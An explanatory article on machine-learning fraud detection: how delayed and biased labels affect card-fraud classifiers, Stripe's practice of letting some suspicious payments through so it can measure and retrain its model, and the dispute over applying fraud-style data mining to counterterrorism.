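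The 2017 study also compared these detectors with a classifier that the researchers trained once and never updated. When labels arrived 15 days late, retraining daily on them brought almost no benefit. In the 2014–15 data, the classifier without updates found 23 compromised cards per 100 checks, the one retrained daily found 24, and the combined detector found 38. The researchers write that the classifier without updates outperformed the one retrained daily, but their table shows that it did slightly worse.

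None of these tests includes a thief who responds to the classifier being tested. The months differ because customers and thieves behaved differently a year later, not because anyone was trying to evade the classifier.

### Frauds that nobody checks

An issuer gets prompt labels only for payments that already look suspicious, which causes selection bias. If payments made with a new fraud method get low scores, no investigator checks them, and the alert classifier gets no examples of the method. The issuer then has to wait for the first late labels.

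Averaging the two scores may prolong the problem. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues note that payments reach the top 100 only with combined scores very close to one, so both classifiers have to rate them as near-certain frauds. Suppose the late-label classifier has learned the new method and scores a payment that uses it at 0.99, while the alert classifier, which has no example of the method, scores the payment at 0.2. The average is about 0.6, so the payment raises no alert and the alert classifier still has no example the next day. The experiments did not isolate new methods, so it is unclear how often this would happen. In a real system, an investigator who recognises the scheme from a few disputed charges can write a scoring rule for it, and the resulting alerts produce the missing labels.

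Statisticians often correct a biased sample by reweighting it. Each labelled payment gets the weight

weight = (average chance of a check) / (this payment's chance of a check)

With 100 checks among 160,000 payments, the average chance of a check is 1 in 1,600. A payment with a 50% chance gets a weight of about 0.001, while one with a chance of 1 in 16,000 gets a weight of 10. These weights are meant to make the checked payments resemble the whole population. In the 2017 study, applying them to the alert classifier lowered alert precision from 73% to 68% in the 2014–15 data and from 73% to 59% in the 2013 data. The payments most likely to be checked are also the most likely frauds, so reweighting reduced the influence of the most useful training examples. The same correction worked when the researchers labelled a random selection of payments above €500, where the chance of a check did not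 depend on whether the payment was a fraud. Reweighting also cannot help with a fraud method that is never checked, because there are no labelled examples of it to weight.

Checking random payments would remove the bias, but Dal Pozzolo and colleagues consider this impractical. Investigators would ignore requests to check payments that are almost certainly genuine, and each random check replaces a check on a risky payment. Random checking would also be slow. If the new method accounts for 200 of about 160,000 payments a day, an issuer that spent all 100 checks on random payments would find one example every eight days on average, no sooner than the late labels arrive. Random checks still miss the payments that the blocking rules refuse. The payment company Stripe fills this gap by deliberately letting some suspicious payments through.

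Selection bias also distorts the issuer's view of its performance. On a day with 304 frauds, a detector with 70% alert precision finds 70 of them. Until the disputes come in, those 70 are the only frauds the issuer knows about, so it appears to have caught every one. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, propose an interim correction that counts each unverified payment by the model's estimate of its probability of fraud. A payment with a 30% probability counts as 0.3 of a fraud until its label arrives. In tests on artificial data and four real datasets, the correction recovered the share of positive cases caught, though only in some settings, and only partly corrected precision. It depends on accurate probabilities, which a classifier is unlikely to give for a new fraud method. If the classifier rates each of the 200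 new frauds at 0.1%, the correction adds only 0.2 of a fraud to the day's count.

### Watching for change without labels

The Dal Pozzolo studies assumed a seven-day delay for simplicity, but issuers may have to wait much longer for labels. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) cites other literature for delays of 30 to 180 days for fraud, because disputes and investigations take time, and 12 to 36 months for consumer loans. A companion paper, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026), adds that financial institutions spend time validating a new model before they use it. Together, the two delays can exceed six months.

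While they wait, issuers can monitor the payments themselves. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of payments in each category, such as a range of amounts, with its share in an earlier period:

PSI = sum over categories of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Companies often treat a population stability index (PSI) above 0.2 as a significant change. If 10% of payments used to exceed €500 and now 27% do, the PSI is just over 0.2. The same calculation can track the model's scores, which shift if the mix of payments changes. More elaborate methods compare many attributes at once. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025), a paper from American Express, describes a method that splits old and new data into small batches, measures how far apart the batches are, and tests whether the new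 ones differ from the training data more than earlier ones did. Batching makes the comparison much faster on large datasets, although the evidence comes from simulations.

Inputs may change for harmless reasons, as when customers buy more in December, and fraud is usually too rare to affect these measures. Suppose 10% of 160,000 daily payments exceed €500 and a new method adds 200 frauds, all above that amount. The share of payments above €500 rises from 10% to 10.11%, which gives a PSI of about 0.000014, roughly 1/14,000 of the usual threshold. An issuer that monitored each shop separately might notice the 200 frauds if they all went through one small shop. But among the thousands of shops it monitored, many would show unusual activity for innocent reasons.

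Monitoring the inputs can't reveal a change in which payments are fraudulent if the payments look the same. Suppose an issuer's customers buy 1,000 gift cards worth €50 each day, and one purchase is fraudulent. A month later there are still 1,000 purchases with the same amounts, times and shops, but 50 are fraudulent. In mathematical terms, the joint probability of a payment's attributes x and its class y is

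P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

In the gift-card example, P(x), the distribution of attributes, stays the same, but P(y | x), the chance that a payment with given attributes is fraudulent, changes. Any monitor that uses only x therefore gives the same readings in both months. A careful thief has a strong incentive to create this situation by imitating ordinary customers.

Solozobov demonstrated both sides of this on 1.37 million loans issued between 2008 and 2018. He trained a simple model on the 2008 loans and applied four monitors to the later years. When he added random noise to borrowers' incomes and debts, the PSI for the inputs rose by up to 1.84. When he instead reversed the outcomes of up to a quarter of the loans, no monitor changed. This result was certain in advance because the monitors don't use outcomes, so the experiment mainly confirms that his software works as intended. The false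 alarms are more informative. Even without tampering, all four monitors had passed their thresholds by 2012 and stayed there, because borrowers and lending standards had changed. A lender that retrained its model regularly would see fewer alarms. His companion paper reports the same failure to detect changed outcomes in 590,000 online payments with simulated delays of 30 to 180 days.

The same paper describes PRODEM, a later method developed on private Mastercard data. It trains a second model to use observable signs to predict each month how much a fraud detector's performance has declined. The second model learns from past declines, so it may miss a new kind.

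Labels from random checks can fill part of the gap, but they also go out of date. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation*, proves that past labels cannot establish today's risk unless the issuer assumes something about how fast that risk can change. The proof describes two possible worlds that are equally consistent with everything the issuer has observed so far. In one, all the payments the issuer automatically approves today are genuine, and in the other they are all frauds.

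Deng therefore asks the issuer to state a maximum rate of change in advance. In the simplest case, in which the checks find no fraud, the number needed is

n = ln(δ) / ln(1 − (α − ρ))

where α is the highest acceptable fraud rate, ρ is the allowance for change since the checks, and δ is the accepted chance of error. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of approved payments are frauds, an issuer needs about 3,000 checks without a fraud if nothing has changed, the same answer as the rule of three gives. If half of the 0.1% has to cover possible changes, it needs about 6,000. Testing many score thresholds repeatedly, as Deng does, takes more.

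Deng tried the method on the same online payments, with random checks on 10% of them, a three-day delay and a 2% limit on fraud among approved payments. If the risk stayed constant, the system could approve 84% of payments automatically. If the risk could rise by 0.05 percentage points a day, the share fell to 5%, and at 0.1 points a day it fell to zero. The actual fraud rate among approved payments was about 1.4%, which left little room under the limit for risk to rise as the evidence aged. Deng found that the historical data were too sparse to choose a useful value for the daily rise.

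### What a few hundred public frauds permit

Few outsiders can repeat these studies because payment records are private. The main exception is a small extract from the 2013 data that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues anonymised and released. This ULB dataset, named after the Université Libre de Bruxelles, covers two days and contains 284,807 payments, of which 492 (0.17%) are frauds.

A few hundred frauds are enough to train a classifier and to study how to handle very unequal classes, but too few to distinguish good detectors from slightly better ones. Deng trained on the first 12 hours, which contain 146 frauds, set thresholds on the next 12 hours, and tested on the second day, which contains 211 frauds. If a detector catches 80% of those 211, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 74% to 85%. The uncertainty is probably larger than that, because one thief may have committed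 several of the frauds.

Deng found that results on this dataset also depend heavily on which payments receive a random check. With 20% of payments checked and no allowance for change, the system could automate 67% of decisions on average, but the share ranged from about 33% to 96% across ten random selections. For online payments in the larger dataset, it ranged from 81% to 88%.

Two days is also too short to include a realistic label delay or a gradual change in fraud, so Deng had to simulate delays in hours. With checks on 10% of payments, the system had enough evidence to automate some decisions in 25% of cases with no delay, but in only 3% with a seven-hour delay. Researchers can't use the ULB data to repeat the comparison between prompt and late labels with a seven-day wait. They could use it to test learning from few examples by hiding all but five or ten of the 146 early frauds, although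 the test frauds would be at most two days newer than the training frauds.

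## Stripe: accepting some fraud in order to measure and learn

In the studies by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, a suspicious payment raised an alert and an investigator found out whether it was fraud. Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, has a model that refuses suspicious payments. Nobody disputes a charge that never went through, so Stripe can't tell whether it stopped a thief or turned away a customer. Michael Manapat, then a manager at Stripe, explained in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk published in 2018, that the company lets through some payments it expects to be fraudulent in order to find out whether they are.

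### How a model spoils the next one's training data

Manapat's example begins at the end of 2013, when Stripe trains a model on payments from January to September and tests it on those from October. The engineers leave out November and December because many disputes over those payments have yet to arrive. The model gives each payment a fraud score from 0 to 100 and does well in the test, so Stripe starts to block every payment that scores above 50.

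A year later, the engineers repeat the procedure with payments from 2014. They use the same algorithm, attributes and amount of data, but the new model performs much worse, both in the test and in service. The main cause is that the first model has been blocking the obvious frauds all year, so the second trains only on frauds that the first missed. Manapat said that fraudsters do change their behaviour, which causes concept drift, but not enough to explain such a large drop.

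He used invented figures to show how this works. Out of a million payments, 900,000 score below 50 and go through, and 10,000 of them prove to be frauds. The other 100,000 score above 50, and about 80,000 of those are frauds. If Stripe blocks all 100,000, the next model trains on data in which 1.1% of payments are fraudulent, when the true share is 9%. It also has no examples of the frauds that were easiest to recognise, so it may give them low scores and let them back in. (Real fraud is much rarer than in this example. Stripe's *How we built it* puts it at about one payment in 1,000.)

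Blocking also prevents Stripe from measuring its current model. If merchants complain that the model is refusing good customers, Stripe can't calculate how many, because it has no outcomes for payments that score above 50. It also can't predict the effect of raising the threshold to 70. Stripe needs an estimate of what would have happened without any blocking to answer either question or to train a sound replacement.

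### Letting one payment in 20 through

Stripe's first remedy was to let through a random 5% of the payments it would otherwise have blocked. In Manapat's example, that is 5,000 of the 100,000 high-scoring payments. Stripe waits for disputes and finds that 4,000 of these payments were fraudulent and 1,000 genuine, so the model's precision is 80%.

Stripe estimates recall, the share of all frauds that the model catches, by counting each released payment 20 times, because each one represents 20 payments that scored above 50.

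| Payments | Genuine | Fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Score below 50, all allowed | 890,000 | 10,000 |
| Score above 50, released | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Score above 50, estimated total | 20,000 | 80,000 |

recall = 80,000 / (80,000 + 10,000) = 0.89

The engineers train the next model with the same weights. They give payments that scored below 50 a weight of 1 and released payments a weight of 20, and they leave out the 95,000 blocked payments. The weighted data then contain 910,000 genuine payments and 90,000 frauds, as they would if Stripe had allowed every payment.

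A payment with a probability q of going through gets a weight of 1/q. It enters the data with probability q, so on average it counts as q × 1/q = 1 payment. Similar weights lowered precision for Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, who chose which payments to check by the detector's ranking. Stripe instead sets each payment's chance of release itself, records it and keeps it above zero. Manapat said the idea came from advertising research at Microsoft and Facebook. In advertising, a company can observe clicks only on the ads it chooses to show.

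The method needs a lot of fraud to give precise answers. Suppose a million payments include 1,000 frauds, and the model catches 800 of them. A 5% release lets about 40 of the 800 through. The estimate of frauds caught could easily be 240 too high or too low, which would put recall anywhere from about 74% to 84%. Stripe can soon narrow that range. Emily Sands, its head of data and AI, says in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model* that the company processes about 50,000 payments a minute, or a million every 20 minutes. A shop with 1,000 payments a month would take about 83 years to reach a million.

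### Releasing fewer of the obvious frauds

Releasing 5% of payments at every score wastes money. A payment with a score of 100 is almost certainly fraudulent, so releasing it costs a lot and reveals little. At a score of 51, the model's prediction is uncertain, so the outcome is more informative. Stripe therefore moved to a release probability that falls as the score rises. It might be 30% at a score of 55 and one in 10,000 at a score of 100. Manapat suggested thinking of this as a budget. The risk team might allow $10,000 of intentional fraud a month and spend most of it near the threshold.

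Each released payment now has its own weight. Manapat worked through a tiny example with four payments that went through:

| Score | Chance of going through | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 1 | Genuine |
| 45 | 100% | 1 | Fraud |
| Between 50 and 62 | 25% | 4 | Genuine |
| 65 | 20% | 5 | Fraud |

With a threshold of 50, the model would block payments with a total weight of 9, of which 5 is fraud, so its precision is 56%. The total weight of fraud is 6, so recall is 83%. Raising the threshold to 62 would increase precision to 100% without changing recall. Four payments are far too few for a real decision, but with enough payments Stripe can use the same data to test any number of thresholds and new models. An ordinary A/B test compares only two models, each handling different customers.

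Suppose that 30,000 of the 100,000 high-scoring payments score 50 to 70, and half of those are frauds. The other 70,000 score higher, and 65,000 of them are frauds. To show the savings from lowering the release rate as scores rise, the table compares releasing 5% of both groups with releasing 10% of the lower group and 1% of the higher group.

| | 5% of both groups | 10% and 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds released | 4,000 | 2,150 |
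| Cost at $100 per fraud | $400,000 | $215,000 |
| Labels for scores of 50 to 70 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Labels for scores above 70 | 3,500 | 700 |
| Standard error of the estimated 80,000 frauds | 1,200 | 2,600 |

The falling release rate cuts the cost by almost half and doubles the number of labels near the threshold, but it halves the accuracy of the total fraud estimate. The estimate gets even less accurate if the release rate becomes very small, because a payment released with a probability of one in 10,000 counts as 10,000 payments. When Stripe first tracked its model's precision and recall over a moving 90-day window, the figures jumped whenever one of these heavily weighted payments entered or left the window.

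The calculations also assume that payments are independent, which they often aren't, because a thief may try the same card ten times in a row. Manapat recommended making one random decision for a whole checkout session, so that all the attempts in it go through or all of them fail. This also keeps thieves from improving their odds by retrying. If each attempt had its own 5% chance of release, a thief who tried ten times would get at least one payment through about 40% of the time.

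Random release suits attacks that are frequent and do little damage. If a new fraud method produces 200 payments a day and the model blocks them all, a 5% release gives Stripe ten examples a day at a cost of $1,000. At the same rate, a defender that blocks one attack a year would wait 20 years on average for one example. If the attack could do $10 billion of damage, no one would let it through to check the detector's accuracy.

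### When blocking costs more than fraud

Stripe's merchants would have to accept some fraud even if the company never released a payment for research. Suppose a fraud costs a merchant L and a wrongly refused sale costs it M. If a payment has a probability p of being fraudulent, allowing it costs p × L on average and blocking it costs (1 − p) × M. Blocking is cheaper when

p × L > (1 − p) × M, or p > M / (M + L)

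If L is $100 and M is $10, the threshold is 10/110, or about 9%. Consider 1,000 payments that each have a 5% chance of being fraudulent. Allowing them all costs the merchant about $5,000 from 50 frauds, while blocking them all costs about $9,500 from 950 lost good sales, so the merchant does better to accept the frauds. The merchant takes this loss even though the score is perfectly calibrated, meaning that exactly 5% of the payments it rates at 5% are frauds. To avoid the loss, the merchant needs more information that separates the 50 frauds from the other 950 payments.

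A merchant that buys an item for $100 and sells it for $110 loses the item if the buyer is a thief and the $10 profit if it refuses an honest customer. In this simple case, the threshold for blocking a payment equals the profit margin. Stripe's *Optimizing payments at scale*, a guide for merchants, compares digital goods sold at a 60% margin with physical goods sold at 8%, and says that the two businesses should tolerate very different levels of fraud. By the formula, the first should block a payment only if it is more than 60% likely to be fraudulent, and the second should block one that is more than 8% likely to be. Dispute fees and penalties from card networks raise L. M is higher if a refused customer never returns and lower if the customer pays with another card.

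The threshold falls as the possible loss grows. If L were $10 billion and M were still $10, the threshold would be one in a billion. By the rule of three, a tester would need about three billion cases without an attack to show that the risk was below that level.

Stripe can also ask for extra proof instead of blocking a payment. The usual method is 3D Secure (3DS), in which the customer confirms the purchase with her bank, for example by entering a code. Suppose 3DS stops 90% of thieves but makes 10% of honest customers give up. With L = $100 and M = $10, the average costs are:

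| Action | Average cost | Cheapest when the fraud probability is |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 100p | Below 1.1% |
| Ask for 3DS | 10p + (1 − p) | 1.1% to 47% |
| Block | 10(1 − p) | Above 47% |

With this option, the merchant blocks far fewer payments, so fewer go unlabelled. If a customer abandons the check, the merchant still can't be sure whether they were a thief or just impatient. Stripe chooses between these actions by estimating the profit from each. At many American banks, few customers complete 3DS, so asking for it may lose sales without reducing fraud.

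The fraud probability also depends on whether an attack is under way. Sands says that Stripe looks for unusual clusters of raised scores at a merchant, such as many from one country, and lowers the blocking threshold for that group of payments. Stripe can respond this way without first learning a new rule for recognising the attack, because a payment is more likely to be fraudulent when fraud is more common in its group. Suppose a payment has a 1% fraud probability when 0.1% of payments in its group are fraudulent. If an attack raises that share to 5%, the same payment has a fraud probability of about 35%, well above the 9% threshold, provided its attributes are as good a guide to fraud as before.

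### Who pays for card fraud

When a cardholder disputes an online purchase, the merchant usually has to return the money. It also pays a dispute fee and has often already shipped the goods, so most of the loss L falls on Stripe's merchants. Under random release, a merchant can therefore lose money on a fraud that Stripe could have blocked, while the label improves the model for every merchant. Manapat treated the cost as a budget and did not discuss whether Stripe compensates the merchants who bear it.

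The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* covers cards issued in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). In 2024, fraud on these cards came to €1.3 billion, or 0.033% of the value of card payments. By number, about 0.015% of payments were fraudulent. This is lower than Stripe's rate of one in 1,000 (0.1%), probably because it includes purchases in shops, where fraud is less common than online.

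Customers bore 38% of card losses in 2024, and their banks and others, such as merchants' payment providers, bore the rest. The report does not show how much the payment providers passed on to merchants. The split varied widely between countries, with banks and other card issuers covering over 80% of losses in Ireland, but customers bearing most of them in Slovakia and Hungary. Payments to merchants outside the EEA, which often don't require customers to confirm their identity, had a fraud rate about 17 times that of domestic payments.

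Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus payment fraud losses rise to €3.7m* (2026) reports newer figures from the Central Bank of Cyprus. In the second half of 2025, the value of card fraud in the euro area fell slightly from a year earlier, although payment fraud of all kinds rose 8% to €1.9 billion. The average fraudulent card or e-money payment was around €100. In Belgium, the average fraudulent card payment in 2025 was €129, according to WAM's *Value of fraudulent transactions rises by 35% to €369 million in 2025* (2026). The $100 in the threshold example is therefore realistic.

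### Learning from other merchants' losses

A merchant on Stripe's network can benefit from examples of fraud that other merchants have already suffered. Sands says that when a merchant sees a card for the first time, there is a 92% chance that Stripe has seen it elsewhere. Samuel Bakouch, a product manager at Stripe, writes in *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business* that when Stripe catches a thief using a stolen card at one business, it flags the thief's device and internet address for all the others. Radar is Stripe's fraud-prevention service.

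Suppose 1,000 merchants face the same new fraud method, and it takes 50 examples to learn a rule that stops it. If each merchant learns alone, they suffer 50,000 frauds between them and lose $5 million, at $100 per fraud. If they share examples, they suffer 50 frauds and lose $5,000, not counting losses while they wait for labels. The detector still needs 50 examples, but at least 950 of the merchants lose nothing while it learns.

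Sharing can even reduce losses on payments that have already gone through. Stripe keeps watching for related fraud in the hours after a purchase and may refund the charge if the same card turns up in a confirmed attack elsewhere. The merchant then avoids a dispute and, if it hasn't shipped the goods, keeps them.

The benefit depends on finding a connection between attacks, which thieves can make harder by changing cards, devices and internet addresses. The first merchants to face a new method still bear the losses that provide the examples. A single company's network shows only part of a fraud. The Paypers' *EPC 2026 fraud report* describes attacks that combine cards, digital wallets and instant transfers, and quotes a warning from the head of the European Payments Council, an association of payment providers, that no institution can see the whole chain. The council wants providers to share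 more information. *Stripe Sessions 2026*, a commentary by the analyst firm Forrester, describes the breadth of Stripe's data as an advantage but notes that large businesses with several payment processors may prefer a fraud service that none of them owns.

### A foundation model for payments

In 2025, Stripe announced a payments foundation model, a large model trained on tens of billions of payments that its engineers can adapt to many tasks. The company said the model had increased its detection rate for card-testing attacks on large businesses by 64% "practically overnight". PYMNTS's *Stripe Calls Out 'Giant Leap' Into Stablecoins and AI* quotes a Stripe news release that reports a rise from 59% to 97%, and Sands gives the same numbers. These figures match the 64% increase, since 97 is 64% more than 59. If they are right, the share of these attacks that Stripe misses fell from 41% to 3%.

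In card testing, criminals who have bought a list of stolen card numbers run a program that tries a tiny purchase with each one to find out which cards still work. Sands describes a criminal hiding a few hundred charges of 30 or 50 cents among a large retailer's hundreds of thousands of genuine ones. Each charge looks harmless by itself. Older models relied on attributes that engineers designed by hand, such as the number of recent charges. Criminals could work round these, for instance by waiting until the eighth day if a model counted activity over the past seven.

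The foundation model converts each payment, together with the recent history of the card, device and merchant, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Sands says Stripe trained the first version in two stages. In the first, the training software hid parts of the payment data and the model had to fill them in, which requires no fraud labels. In the second, engineers trained it to give similar payments similar embeddings. A smaller model then uses the embeddings to decide, within tens of milliseconds, whether to block a payment. In one of Sands's examples, 200 almost identical requests arrive from changing internet addresses, about 40 seconds apart. Their embeddings form a tight group away from the ordinary payments, and Stripe blocks the requests.

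Stripe's announcement does not give the number of attacks in the test or the share of honest payments that the new system blocked. Outsiders cannot check the figures without Stripe's private records, and no independent test seems to have appeared. Reliable labels are also hard to get. Stripe said in 2022 that card networks do not label card testing, so it had to develop its own method. Sands says that Stripe first used the foundation model internally to find suspected attacks, which experts then checked. Training Stripe's older model on the results improved it considerably, according to Sands. If Stripe then measured detection with labels that the foundation model had helped to find, attacks that this model missed could be absent from the count, which would make the 97% figure too high. Stripe has not explained how it handled this.

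Even if accurate, the result is little evidence of how well AI learns from a few attacks. Card testing is extremely common, and Stripe blocked more than 20 million attempts on the worst day of a wave in 2022. One attack may consist of hundreds of nearly identical charges, and this repetition makes it detectable. A novel attack consisting of a single payment would have no such repetition. Sands says engineers can now build a model for a new task in a weekend instead of a quarter, but she doesn't say how many labelled examples it needs. To find out, Stripe could hide all but five examples of one type of fraud, train both the old and new systems on those five, and compare how many later cases each catches at the same false-positive rate.

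The improvement may also have several causes. The new system differs from the old one in size, training data and use of payment histories, and Stripe has not reported how much each contributed. Some of the company's earlier gains came from much simpler changes. In 2022, it limited how many requests it would accept in a short period, which stopped nearly 40 million card-testing payments that year. It also cut the time needed to launch an updated model from a day or two to an hour. In the earlier example of 200 frauds a day at $100 each, launching in an hour instead of a day would save about $19,000 each time a new fraud method appeared.

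Stripe's 2026 figures are also self-reported. Bakouch reports that models customised with a merchant's own data, such as its product catalogue, found at least 15% more fraud for their first users without more false positives. Stripe states in its guide that Radar reduces fraud by 38% on average, but gives 32% on its product page. According to the guide, Stripe has expanded its fraud model's training data from roughly 800 million payments to more than 11 billion to cover more countries, products and types of fraud.

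## Counterterrorism after 2001: the dispute over carrying fraud methods across

After the September 11 attacks in 2001, American officials and software companies hoped that the methods banks used to find fraud could find terrorists before they struck. The best-known project was the Defense Department's Total Information Awareness, whose documents mentioned software that would learn patterns automatically. Congress ended its funding in 2003 over privacy concerns. But in May 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, counted 14 planned or working data-mining programmes for analysing intelligence and detecting terrorist activity. Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, report this count and argue that methods like those used against fraud cannot find terrorists.

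### From PayPal to Palantir

The software company Palantir grew out of fraud detection at PayPal, the online payment service. According to The Hustle's *Roommates, PayPal fraud, and the unconventional story behind Palantir*, fraud once exceeded 1% of PayPal's volume, and the company built tools to help people track the fraudsters. After PayPal was sold in 2002, its co-founder Peter Thiel suggested to Alex Karp that they use the same method to stop terrorism, and they launched Palantir in 2004. The CIA's venture capital arm was its first outside investor, and until 2010 Palantir sold only to intelligence, law enforcement and defence customers (Lev-Ram, 2016, *Palantir Connects the Dots With Big Data*). Companies later provided most of its revenue, but government contracts now bring in more again, according to Fortune's *How Palantir made it big on big data* (2025).

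Palantir's software combines records from many sources and searches them for connections. An analyst who already has a suspect can use such software to find people who share his address or sent him money, without needing examples of past attacks. So Palantir's origins in fraud detection don't show that a detector trained on frauds, or trained the way fraud detectors are, can pick out terrorists. Palantir neither confirms nor denies that it helped find Osama bin Laden and says little about its other work for governments, so outsiders can't easily judge how well its tools perform.

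### Starting from a suspect or from a pattern

Jeff Jonas, then an IBM scientist, and Jim Harper of the libertarian Cato Institute distinguish two kinds of search. A subject-based search starts from a known person or thing and follows links to others. Suppose an informant in Europe reports that a man visited an Afghan training camp, business records in Texas show he later took scuba lessons, and a computer captured in Pakistan contains an al-Qaeda plan for divers to mine cruise ships. Together, these facts may justify an investigation, although none means much alone.

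A pattern-based search starts without a suspect and compares everyone's records with a statistical profile, much as a card issuer's classifier scores every payment. Jonas and Harper call this predictive data mining, and it is the only kind of search they oppose.

They argue that a subject-based search might have prevented the September 11 attacks. In January 2000, covert surveillance found two of the future hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, at a terrorist planning meeting in Malaysia. The FBI didn't start looking for them until late August 2001. It assigned the search for al-Mihdhar to one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead and had 30 days to open a case. Al-Hazmi was listed in the San Diego phone book under his own name. The hijackers shared addresses, phone numbers and credit cards, so finding one could have led the FBI to others.

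Jonas and Harper admit that this is easy to see in hindsight, and their account leaves out the other leads the FBI had to follow. But officials had put both men on a watchlist on August 24, 18 days before the attacks, so this search did not depend on knowing what would happen.

### Too few attacks, each one different

Jonas and Harper point out that companies build predictive models from very large numbers of examples. Retailers have records of millions of customers, and fraud models use many thousands of known frauds a year. Terrorists make relatively few attempts, and a major incident happens only once or twice every few years. Each is also planned and carried out differently. Jonas and Harper conclude that a model has no valid pattern to learn.

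In the earlier example of a bank that records 20 attributes, six varied frauds gave a 77% chance of catching the next one. A government that sees one or two major incidents every few years would need about a decade to collect six, and the 77% would still apply only if every attack used the same method. If attacks differ as much as Jonas and Harper say, waiting longer will not help.

They add that prediction is weak even when examples are plentiful. They imagine a retailer that profiles its 1,000 best customers by income, family size, home value and magazine subscriptions, then sends advertisements to similar households near a new shop. Typically, well over 90% of the people such a retailer contacts buy nothing, which it can accept because each wasted advertisement costs about a dollar.

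Anomaly detection doesn't need examples of past attacks, but almost everyone is unusual in some way. If an agency records 100 independent habits, each unusual in 1% of people, 63% of people will have at least one unusual habit. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) warns that the more characteristics an agency considers together, the more likely an innocent person is to stand out.

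Terrorists can also avoid detection by acting normally. Jonas and Harper say that an anomaly search could then be worse than a random one. Investigating a random 1% of the population would reach 1% of the terrorists on average, while investigating the most unusual 1% would miss every terrorist who looks ordinary. This argument assumes that people can prepare an attack without doing anything unusual, which is easier for a lone gunman than for a team that needs flying lessons.

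### Three million suspects

Terrorists are so rare that even an accurate detector would produce many false alarms. Jonas and Harper cite the law professor Jeffrey Rosen's example of a system designed to identify the 19 hijackers. If it were 99% accurate and screened nearly 300 million people, it would flag about 3 million. Even if those included all 19 hijackers, only about one in 158,000 would be a terrorist. If each case took an investigator one day, 12,000 investigators would need a year to check them all. Jonas and Harper warn that this work would take investigators away from real leads and expose millions of innocent people to surveillance.

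The security expert Bruce Schneier had made a similar argument in *Data Mining for Terrorists* in March 2006, nine months before their paper. He wrote that data mining works best when there is a well-defined profile to search for, a reasonable number of attacks a year, and only minor consequences from false alarms. Card fraud meets all three conditions. Many thieves buy luxury goods or things they can easily resell, they use millions of stolen cards a year, and the issuer can deal with a false alarm by making a phone call. Schneier argued that terrorist plots have no well-defined profile and are very rare, and that false alarms about them waste investigators' time and intrude on innocent people.

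Schneier imagined a system that examines a trillion events a year, such as calls, emails and purchases, to find ten plots. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it would raise 10 billion false alarms a year, or about 27 million a day. Even at one in a million, it would raise about 2,750 a day. A commenter on his blog objected that he had counted by card for fraud but by event for terrorism. Counting by event does exaggerate the workload, because ten billion alarms a year is about 33 for every American, and the police would investigate each person only once. But counting people still leaves Rosen's 3 million suspects.

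The cost of false alarms has to be weighed against the loss from a missed attack. If checking a suspect costs $1,000, checking 3 million suspects would cost $3 billion, which is less than the damage from one $10 billion attack. But new plots can begin at any time, so the government would have to keep screening. If it screened once a year and such an attack occurred once in 20 years, it would spend $60 billion to prevent $10 billion of damage. At $100 a check, it would spend $6 billion over those 20 years, and the screening might pay for itself if it caught the terrorists, leaving aside the harm to privacy. But Jonas and Harper argue that, because examples are missing, nobody knows how to build a detector that is 99% accurate at this task.

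### The Seisint list

Hank Asher, who owned the data company Seisint, tried to build a profile in the days after September 11. He searched his records for people with characteristics, including ethnicity and religion, that he thought might suggest ties to terrorism, and got 32,000 names. At one point, an algorithm he wrote reduced these to 419. His final list of the most serious threats had 1,200 names, including five of the hijackers who had died in the attacks. Jonas and Harper take this account from a book by the journalist Robert O'Harrow.

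They describe the list as having a false-positive rate of more than 99%, meaning that more than 99% of the people on it were not hijackers. Its precision, the share who were hijackers, was only 0.4%. Asher's list still did far better than chance, because it included about a quarter of the 19 hijackers, while a random list of 1,200 Americans would almost certainly have included none.

But Asher knew who the attackers were and how they had carried out the plot, so he was in effect testing his profile on the case he had used to build it. There was no second attack of the same kind to test it on. Jonas and Harper therefore consider the list an example of how misleading hindsight can be. An agency that used the profile to look for the next group might find none of its members and still have more than a thousand people to investigate.

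### Screening in stages

In *On the Efficacy of Data Mining for Security Applications* (2009), Ted Senator, then at the defence contractor SAIC, replied to critics including Jonas and Harper. He agreed that a single test would raise too many false alarms, but said that no serious designer would rely on one. A first stage using easily obtained information can rule out most people, and later stages can use information that is harder to obtain on the rest. A human analyst should then examine the remaining cases before anyone takes action. An anonymous commenter on Schneier's blog had made the same point in 2006, noting that doctors screen for rare diseases this way, but agreed with Schneier that the first stage would be useless for terrorism.

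Senator's example has 3,000 terrorists in a population of 300 million. A single test that is 99.9% accurate would flag about 100 innocent people for every terrorist. He then assumes the agency can identify a high-risk 5% of the population in which terrorists are ten times as common. It screens this group in two stages, one 99% accurate and the other 99.9% accurate, and follows the links from anyone it finds. Senator says this would detect almost all terrorist groups of reasonable size.

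In the table, "ten times" means ten times the average rate, so the high-risk group of 15 million people includes 1,500 terrorists.

| Screening method | Terrorists flagged | Innocent people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, whole population | 2,997 | 300,000 | 1% |
| Two independent stages, whole population | 2,967 | 3,000 | 50% |
| Two independent stages, high-risk group | 1,484 | 150 | 91% |
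| Two stages with the same false alarms, high-risk group | 1,484 | 15,000 | 9% |

The 91% figure assumes that the stages make their errors independently. If the second stage examined everyone in the high-risk group, it would wrongly flag 0.1% of the innocent people, or about 15,000. If its errors are independent of the first stage's, only one in 100 of these people will reach it, leaving 150 wrongly flagged. If the first stage wrongly flags the same 15,000 people, it does not reduce that number at all.

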